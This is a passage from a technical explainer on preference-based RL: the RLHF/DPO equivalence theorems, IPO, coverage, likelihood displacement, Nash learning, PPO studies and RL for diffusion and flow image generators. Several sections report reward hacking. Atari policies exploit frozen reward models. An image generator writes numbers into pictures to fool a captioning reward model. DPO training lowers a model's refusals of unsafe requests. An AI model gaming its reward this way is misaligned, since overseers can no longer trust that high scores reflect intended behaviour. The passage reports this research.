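which is the same as the gradient of k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. The paper notes that this gradient also becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy, though generally less so than those of k1 and k3.

The uncorrected version remains common. In September 2026, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* still described k3 in the loss as part of the standard GRPO update. Other developers have dropped the penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, which did so to let the policy explore more and to save memory. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

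## When RLHF and DPO should agree in theory

In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, but training may not reach it with both methods. Whether both should reach it depends on how people's preferences are structured, which answers the comparisons cover and what the networks can represent.

### A general objective for learning from preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, wrote an objective that contains no reward model. For one prompt, it is

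average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The answer y comes from the policy being trained, and the answer y′ it is compared with comes from a fixed distribution μ, such as the model that wrote the answers for the comparisons. P(y beats y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The non-decreasing function Ψ sets how much each increase in that probability counts.

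RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the objective has the same optimum as reward minus a KL penalty.

The simplest alternative is Ψ(q) = q, which gives *identity preference optimization* (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes IPO as RLHF with an answer's average probability of winning as the reward. In the three-answer example, where the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, answers A, B and C beat an answer from the reference model with probabilities 0.34, 0.54 and 0.84.

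### IPO and near-certain preferences

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 2.20 gained by raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Under IPO, the first change is worth 0.009 and the second 0.4.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show the consequence with two answers that start out equally likely, where everyone prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this certainty only with an infinite gap in reward. DPO's optimal policy therefore gives the first answer a probability of 1, however large β is, and the KL penalty has no effect. IPO instead uses each answer's probability of beating an answer drawn at random from the same pair, which is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The optimal probability of the first answer is then sigmoid(0.5 / β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

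Data can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, five independent comparisons will all favour it about a third of the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. RLHF has the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early also limits the problem.

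IPO can learn directly from comparisons too. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

(log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) − 1 / (2β))²

The IPO loss is lowest when DPO's implicit reward, β × log(π / π_ref), is exactly 0.5 higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one in every comparison, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as this gap grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both on three answers with one comparison for each pair. DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. All the paper's experiments are small problems like this one, and none uses a language model.

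Hu and colleagues prove that IPO and DPO share another weakness. Under mild assumptions, if either method improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Moving away from the reference can almost always reduce both losses, regardless of the reference's quality. This gives little reason to prefer RLHF, because its optimum also multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/β), whether the reference is good or poor on a given prompt.

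### The equivalence theorems

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under certain conditions. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the reward functions that the policy can represent through its log-probabilities. Training must find the exact optimum at each stage, and the class of policies must contain the best policy for the DPO loss. The proofs set β to 1 and place no condition on the number of comparisons or on which answers the comparisons cover.

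A simpler version of the theorem omits the reference model and uses an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. The proof has three steps:

1. Fitting a reward model is *maximum likelihood* estimation, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed human choices most probable. This is the same as minimising KL(data ‖ predicted choices).
2. The offline method minimises the same loss, with log π(y) as the score of answer y. Both searches cover the same functions, so they find the same one. If π̂ is the offline solution, the fitted reward is r̂(y) = log π̂(y).
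3. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimises KL(π ‖ e^r̂ / Z). Since e^r̂ is π̂, which already adds up to 1, this is KL(π ‖ π̂). Its minimum is zero, at π = π̂.

Geometrically, each minimisation is a *projection*, which finds the closest member of a set. RLHF projects the data onto the set of reward models and then projects the result onto the set of policies. The offline method projects the data directly onto the set of policies. When the two sets match, the second projection in RLHF loses nothing, and both methods produce the same policy.

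The argument is much the same with a reference model. DPO's score is log(π / π_ref), so the fitted reward r̂ is log(π_DPO / π_ref). The target of reinforcement learning is then π_ref × e^r̂, which equals π_DPO.

### Why the extra steps seem redundant

Swamy and colleagues found, as earlier teams had, that online training did better than offline training in experiments. This is surprising because these theorems make the additional work in RLHF seem unnecessary. Developers compute the reward model from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. This is an instance of the *data processing inequality* from information theory. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add information about people either, because the reward model supplies the scores. In principle, one could calculate the optimal policy from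 the reward model without sampling anything.

Redundant information can still be useful. Swamy and colleagues compare it to filling in extra squares of a Sudoku puzzle, which makes the solution easier to find even if the original numbers already determined it. They argue that online training has an advantage because a good reward model can be easier to learn than a good policy. In either case, no new human judgements enter the process, so the advantage must arise because the theorems' assumptions fail.

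### Answers that the comparisons leave out

Suppose people compare only A and B in the three-answer example, and B wins 73% of the time. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1. This fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C almost excluded | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 | lowest possible |
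| C unchanged | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | lowest possible |
| C dominant | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | lowest possible |

If each answer had its own logit, training from the reference would end near the middle row. In a real network, answers share weights, so training could end elsewhere. RLHF has no human judgement of C either, but its reward model still scores C. That score and the KL penalty together determine a single optimal policy, whose quality depends on how well the reward model extrapolates.

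*Coverage* measures how well the available data represent the answers that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two versions, for the case where the reference model wrote the answers that people compared. *Global coverage* puts a limit C on the ratio

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

for every policy π and every answer y. *Local coverage* requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

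Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee on the penalised reward, while RLHF needs only local coverage. Their counterexample for DPO also has three answers, and the third has zero probability under the reference. A policy can have almost exactly the right implicit rewards on the first two answers and still give the third a small probability, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. Language models give every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite in practice, but it could be very large. DPO's loss doesn't measure it because the loss uses only answers from the dataset.

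RLHF measures the divergence on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R / β. Its shortfall from the best possible penalised reward is then at most proportional to

C × √(average squared error of the reward model)

where C is now the limit for local coverage. Under global coverage, DPO has a bound of the same form with the larger C.

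For text, the global version is unattainable in practice. There are more than 10^510 possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability below 10^−510. A policy could choose that answer every time, which makes C larger than 10^510. The bound for RLHF can also be loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 100. The theorems show that the methods differ in the worst case, but not how much they differ for an actual model.

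This result is consistent with the equivalence theorems, which don't depend on coverage but do assume that RLHF and DPO have matching classes of reward functions. The classes differ here because Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, as developers often do, while DPO's implicit reward is a logarithm with no such limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give an uncovered answer an unlimited score.

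They also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. PPO's published win rate was still higher. Swamy and colleagues take this gap as evidence that weak regularisation explains only part of online training's advantage.

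### How on-policy sampling improves coverage

Coverage can also change during training. Suppose a very good answer has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model. Only about 1 in 500 pairs sampled from that model will include it. If a first round of training raises its probability to 0.1, nearly 1 in 5 pairs in the next round will include it, so people's choices will provide much more information about it.

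Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call this the *coverage improvement principle*. They analysed a version of DPO that samples pairs from the current policy, obtains new preference labels, updates the policy and repeats. If each batch is large enough, the update moves the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. To get within a small error ε of the target, the number of comparisons needed grows as follows:

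| Source of the answers | Comparisons needed, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Current policy, updated in rounds | C × log(1 / ε) |
| Initial policy only | C / ε² |

C measures how poorly the initial policy covers the target. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 100. The lower rate for the initial policy limits every offline method in the worst case, including RLHF-style methods that first fit a reward model to the same data.

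The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simplified policy whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, and new labels that follow the true human preferences. In Swamy and colleagues' puzzle, by contrast, a reward model trained once on old comparisons labels all the new answers. Kim and colleagues therefore explain why collecting new judgements during training helps, but not why RLHF would beat DPO when both use the same fixed set of comparisons.

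### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer while its loss improves. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start at 0.3, and training changes them to 0.2 and 0.02. At β = 1, the implicit reward gap rises from 0 to 2.3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.4 to 0.78. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*.

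Training on a single comparison can't lower the chosen answer's probability if every answer has its own logit, because DPO then raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. A language model instead computes a token's logit as the dot product of two vectors, one for the text so far (the *hidden embedding*) and one for the token. Training on one comparison moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which changes the logits of other tokens too.

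For example, suppose people prefer "No" to "Never", and the tokens have the simple vectors below. The difference between the two is (1, −1). Moving the text's vector by that amount, with the token vectors held fixed, has the following effect:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
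| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has increased most. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what they share.

Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

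In a second experiment, the researchers trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers and labelled refusals as preferable. In more than 70% of cases both answers were refusals, so the answers in a pair were often very similar. DPO reduced the refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.4% to 33.4% on its training requests, with similar falls on test requests.

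To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings across each answer's tokens, giving H_w for the chosen answer and H_l for the rejected one. They then calculate

score = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding. Higher scores predicted larger falls in the chosen answer's probability. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented it but raised refusals less.

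IPO does not solve the problem, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with it too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference ratio but doesn't keep each probability close to its own reference value.

Lowering the chosen answer's probability is sometimes correct. At β = 1, the optimal policy in the three-answer example lowers B from 0.30 to 0.15, although B usually beats A, because C is better than both. Song and colleagues show how DPO can raise the probability of a better answer that is missing from the data. Suppose a poor, a medium and a good answer start out equally likely, and the network can change their logits only in proportion to quality. Training on a comparison in which medium beats poor might change the logits by −1, 0 and 1. The probabilities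 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the good answer gains even though it was not in the comparison. The same kind of extrapolation raised "Yes" in the other example, and it helps only when the network's features match what people value.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model imposes a single ranking, but a group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Take three groups of equal size that rank answers D, E and F as follows:

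- E, then D, then F
- D, then F, then E
- F, then E, then D

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer E to answer D, two-thirds prefer D to F, and two-thirds prefer F to E. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that either answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

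Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, provided that some finite set of scores fits the data best. Both methods then optimise for the same scores, which summarise people's preferences inaccurately.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar cycle with groups of 30%, 35% and 35%. In its example, 65% of people prefer E to D, 67.5% prefer D to F, and 67.5% prefer F to E. The best-fitting reward scores are about 0.03 for D, 0 for F and −0.03 for E. A policy that maximises this reward without a penalty always answers D, although 65% of people prefer E. A small change in group sizes can make it always answer E instead.

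Munos and colleagues instead propose maximizing a policy's lowest probability of winning against any other policy. The resulting policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two policies each submit an answer and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. In the example, the equilibrium gives D, E and F probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Every answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so no rival policy can win more often than that. The probabilities also change gradually as the groups change in size.

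A KL penalty already reduces the difference between the two objectives. If all three answers have equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, RLHF's optimum assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32 to D, E and F, and the strongest rival wins only 52% of the time. The Nash solution has a larger advantage when the penalty is weak. Whether a mixture serves people better than one consistent answer is partly a question of fairness.

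Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. The policy writes one answer and an opponent writes the other. The predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer is the reward in an ordinary policy gradient update. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one, so its answers change during training.

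The changing opponent is essential. Offline IPO also avoids the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares each answer with a fixed distribution, so each answer still gets a single score. In the example with unequal groups, IPO would also rank D first if D, E and F were equally likely as opponents. Munos and colleagues note that an online version of IPO, which compares answers from the current policy, approximates the Nash equilibrium.

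## Experiments with simulated robots, games and image generators

Researchers first tested both PPO and deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons on simulated robots and games. A simulator can easily run millions of steps and compute an exact score. Later experiments used image generators, whose outputs usually have no exact score. These experiments test whether policy gradients still work when the output is neither a movement nor text.

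### PPO's first results

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 with tests on seven simulated robot tasks, such as walking, hopping and swimming. They compared several ways of limiting each update, with three million-step runs of each method on every task. Each score below is the average of one method's 21 runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

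| Limit on each update | Best setting tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| None | – | −0.39 |

Clipping's lead depended on the value of ε. With ε = 0.3, clipping scored 0.70, below the best version of either penalty. The negative score in the last row comes from one task, making a simulated robot called the half-cheetah run, where unlimited updates left the policy far worse than a random one.

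PPO also beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, it was compared with A2C, a simple policy gradient method with a critic, and ACER, a more complicated method that also learns from stored experience. The table shows the number of games in which each method had the highest score.

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
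| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

The first measure favours fast learning and the second favours final performance. PPO usually learned faster, but ACER more often finished with the higher score. PPO's advantage over ACER was therefore partly its simplicity, since implementing it means changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

### How much of the gain came from clipping

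OpenAI's standard PPO program differed from the TRPO programs of the time in its objective and in several implementation details. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such details that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the program rescales rewards, normalises the robot's sensor readings, starts the networks from specially scaled weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate over time. Almost any policy gradient method could use these techniques, so the researchers trained both PPO and TRPO with and without them. They trained at least 80 policies for each number in this table.

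| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, details chosen by search | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Researchers usually compared PPO with the details to TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points in that comparison, and giving TRPO the same details closes 423 points of the gap. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details overtakes PPO and leads by 224 points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details matter more than the choice between the two algorithms. The Humanoid results support this less clearly, because TRPO's lead there is larger than the 132 points that the details added to PPO. But those results are evidence against the view that clipping made PPO better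 than TRPO.

Tuning probably explains why the last row seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and kept the other settings fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings and ended up with policy learning rates five to eight times lower than PPO's. Smaller steps can keep the policy close to its previous version without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping didn't keep PPO's probability ratios within their limits, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

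A larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), found more benefit from PPO's objective. The researchers trained more than 250,000 policies on five robot tasks, randomly varying over 50 design choices. PPO's objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. It still did best on the two hardest tasks when each rival objective had its best settings. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, which the researchers attribute to its inability to handle data that becomes outdated during repeated passes over a batch.

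The scores in that study estimate what a developer would achieve after trying about 20 random configurations. Engstrom and colleagues instead tuned the unclipped version specifically. Both results make sense if clipping mainly makes PPO less sensitive to its other settings, which is useful when each training run takes too much compute to repeat many times.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also confirmed that small details have large effects. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the critic's targets was essential on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Clipping the critic's predictions, one of the nine details in OpenAI's program, reduced performance at every threshold they tried.

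PPO's theory poorly describes what happens during these runs. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated the true gradient from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, a typical batch. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Although the policies improved, the similarity was low, particularly on Humanoid and late in training, and sometimes it was zero or negative.

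The critic's predictions were also wrong by about 50% on Walker2d. But policies trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so even a poor critic was very useful. Late in training, steps that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the true reward. For PPO, this happened even when Ilyas and colleagues used far more data, so noise alone doesn't explain it.

Such thorough studies are possible because the simulations take little compute, but relying on simulations limits how far the results apply. Schulman and colleagues used policies with only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple random search matched PPO and TRPO on many of the same benchmarks. These policies also start from random weights, whereas a language model begins preference training with weights from pretraining, so the findings about how to initialise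 a policy do not directly apply to it.

### Learning robot tasks from 700 comparisons

All these experiments used rewards that a programmer had written. Christiano and colleagues replaced the written reward with one learned from people's choices, using TRPO for simulated robots and A2C for Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulator, and the algorithm updated it to increase the predicted reward.
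2. The program selected pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and showed them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The policy's reward therefore changed throughout training, which is why the researchers chose policy gradients. They made one adjustment to TRPO, retuning its entropy bonus, because a policy that has settled on one way of acting may not explore enough when the reward changes.

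Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose either clip, call it a tie or say the two were impossible to compare, and usually answered within three to five seconds. The reward model scored every time step, and the sum of these scores over a clip was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs for which those models' predictions differed most.

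They also removed clues to the true reward. A simulation that stops when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, so they removed these endings. In the Atari games, they covered the part of the screen that shows the score.

With 700 comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as TRPO trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. To measure the quality of human judgements, the researchers also generated artificial comparisons from the true reward. On most tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as artificial ones and equally efficient. The results for human labels come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks.

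With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, probably because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the policy got useful feedback sooner. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better than artificial ones because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. A learned reward can thus be easier to optimise than the true one. Razin and colleagues later found the same in the early stages of training language models.

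The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Policies trained on artificial comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider but never matched them on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human comparisons, the policy failed to clear the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained on the true reward with A3C, a close relative of A2C. A policy that explores at random rarely passes another car, but people preferred clips in which it made progress towards passing one.

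The method was mainly intended to teach behaviour for which no reward existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and demonstrated success with videos rather than scores.

Comparisons were cheap enough to collect throughout training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. These figures depend on a person being able to judge each clip in a few seconds, which is rarely possible with a long written answer.

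### What happens when the reward model stops learning

Christiano and colleagues also tested a version that collected all its comparisons at the start, and it performed poorly. The reward model never learned from the behaviour that the policy developed later, so it learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error was not the cause, because the comparisons in this test came from the true score.

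*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested, on nine games, whether a reward model can safely be frozen once it has guided a policy to good performance. They combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player, then took the reward model from the best run on each game and used it, unchanged, to train a new policy from scratch.

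In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. The frozen reward models did not perform significantly better than continually updated ones in any of the nine games. A reward model that works with one policy may be unreliable with another, because the new policy can explore situations that the first never reached. Exploits could also appear in the original runs, but they didn't last because new comparisons marked the exploiting behaviour as bad.

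The researchers used the true scores to find one source of these exploits. The learned rewards usually agreed well with the true score over 1,000 steps but less well over 25 steps. A reward model that gives a reward at slightly the wrong moment can still rank ordinary play correctly, but a policy can exploit the timing error.

Human labels caused a different problem, because people were judging something other than the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball sometimes led to more reward because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which do not lower the score, and the policy became passive. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this mismatch. The researchers could detect it only because these games have a score.

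In these experiments, Ibarz and colleagues trained with a form of DQN (deep Q-network) rather than a policy gradient method. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. A learned reward can therefore be exploited under quite different algorithms. The researchers also compared DQN, without the expert recordings, with the earlier policy gradient results.

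| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | Policy gradient, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither method is consistently better, and the different numbers of comparisons make this only a rough test. Policy gradients are not the only way to optimise a learned reward, but they apply to more kinds of action than DQN does. DQN compares predictions for every available action, which is easy with the 18 actions of an Atari game. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown DQN to work well on robot tasks, where an action is a set of continuous forces.

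### Denoising steps as actions

An image generator also has a continuous output. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until an image appears. The probability of the finished image is too hard to compute because many different sequences of steps could have produced it. This seems to rule out a policy gradient, which needs ∇log π.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives after the last step. At each step, the network predicts an average μ for the next image and the sampler adds random noise of known size σ, so the log-probability of the step has a simple formula:

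log π(next image | current image, prompt) = −‖next image − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The double bars mean the length of the difference over all the numbers in the image. For a single number with μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.1, if the sampler draws 0.60, the formula gives −0.5 plus the constant. If an update moves μ to 0.52, the formula gives −0.32 plus the same constant, so the probability ratio is e^0.18, or about 1.2. If the finished image scored above average, the policy gradient moves μ towards the sampled value, and otherwise it moves μ away.

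The method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), has two versions. One is REINFORCE with one update per batch. The other takes four updates per batch with PPO's clipping, and it did slightly better. For image generation, the clip range had to be 0.0001, 2,000 times narrower than PPO's usual 0.2.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with *reward-weighted regression*, which generates images and then repeats the model's ordinary training on them, giving high-scoring images more weight. They used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and three rewards. One favored images that compress to small files, another favored images that compress to large files, and the third was the score from a network trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive images are. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached a clearly higher reward on all three tasks. DDPO also sampled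 new images more often, so the researchers made reward-weighted regression sample more often too. This helped up to a point, but DDPO still reached a higher reward.

They also trained the generator to follow prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A second AI model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded on the dolphin prompt, so training on that prompt alone would probably have given the policy gradient nothing to reinforce. Training on many animals and activities together solved this, because the generator could apply what it learned from easier prompts to harder ones. It also improved on animals and activities outside the training set.

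With enough training, the generator exploited these rewards. When the goal was a large file, it eventually produced pure noise, which is hard to compress. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the text misled the model that described the images. The researchers used no KL penalty. They inspected the images by eye and chose the last version of the generator before the images deteriorated.

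There are more alternatives to policy gradients for images than for text. An image can change by tiny amounts, so when the reward is a neural network, one can calculate how each pixel affects the score and use that gradient to improve the image. Black and colleagues tried one such method, which steers the generator without retraining it. For the prompt "wolf", it raised the predicted attractiveness from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63. They tested only one prompt, and other methods use the reward's gradient to retrain the generator itself. Policy gradients are most useful when the reward's gradient can't be calculated, as with file size or a count of objects.

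### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer image generators use *flow matching*. They also turn noise into an image step by step, but they usually add no randomness after the initial noise. The policy therefore can't explore alternative steps, and calculating the probability ratio takes much more computation.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to every step during training, and a correction to keep the overall distribution of images the same. Each step then has a bell-shaped distribution, as in DDPO, and GRPO can compare a group of images made from the same prompt. Too little noise slows learning because the images are too similar, while too much ruins the images and makes training fail. Training with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 was more than four times faster and did not lower the final reward.

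The KL penalty is also simpler than for text. When the policy and the reference model add the same amount of noise, the divergence at each step is exactly

‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²)

so training needs none of the sampling estimates that cause trouble in language models. With μ = 0.52, μ_ref = 0.50 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.02.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that specify the number, colour and position of objects. An object detector checked the images and supplied the reward. The table shows accuracy on new prompts of this kind, and automatic scores for image quality and human preference on a separate set of prompts.

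| Model | Accuracy | Image quality | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Accuracy reached the same level with and without the penalty, but without it the images became much worse in ways that the object detector did not measure. The penalty prevented most of this damage but made training take longer. Training on prompts for two to four objects also raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%, so the gain was not just memorisation.

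Liu and colleagues then used PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images. When they trained the generator without a KL penalty, its automatic quality scores did not fall, but it converged on a single style and produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. The quality scores did not reflect this because they are computed one image at a time, and the researchers suspect that the scores also overlap with what PickScore rewards. Such failures are harder to find in image generation because there is no hidden true score to check against.

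GRPO-style training of flow-matching models has become common. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic recipe as group-relative advantages with PPO's clipped objective. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that this recipe assigns credit poorly because every denoising step gets the same advantage. A step that spoiled part of an otherwise good image is reinforced along with the rest.

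### DPO for image generators

DPO needs the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and under the reference model. For a denoising step, the formula above turns the logarithm of this ratio into a difference between two errors:

log(π / π_ref) = (‖next image − μ_ref‖² − ‖next image − μ‖²) / (2σ²)

The implicit reward of an image is β times the sum of this quantity over all the steps. The reward is positive when the policy predicts the steps better than the reference model does. In the example with a sampled value of 0.60, moving μ from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.18 × β to the reward.

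A dataset of human comparisons contains the finished images but not the steps that produced them. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, therefore adds noise to each image and measures how well the policy and the reference model remove it. Training pushes the policy to improve on the reference model more when denoising the chosen image than when denoising the rejected one.

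Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with Flow-DPO, a version of DPO for flow models developed by an overlapping team. They report that Flow-GRPO outperformed Flow-DPO by a large margin and also beat supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and online versions of all three methods. The online versions also trained on new images, so new data alone does not explain Flow-GRPO's advantage.

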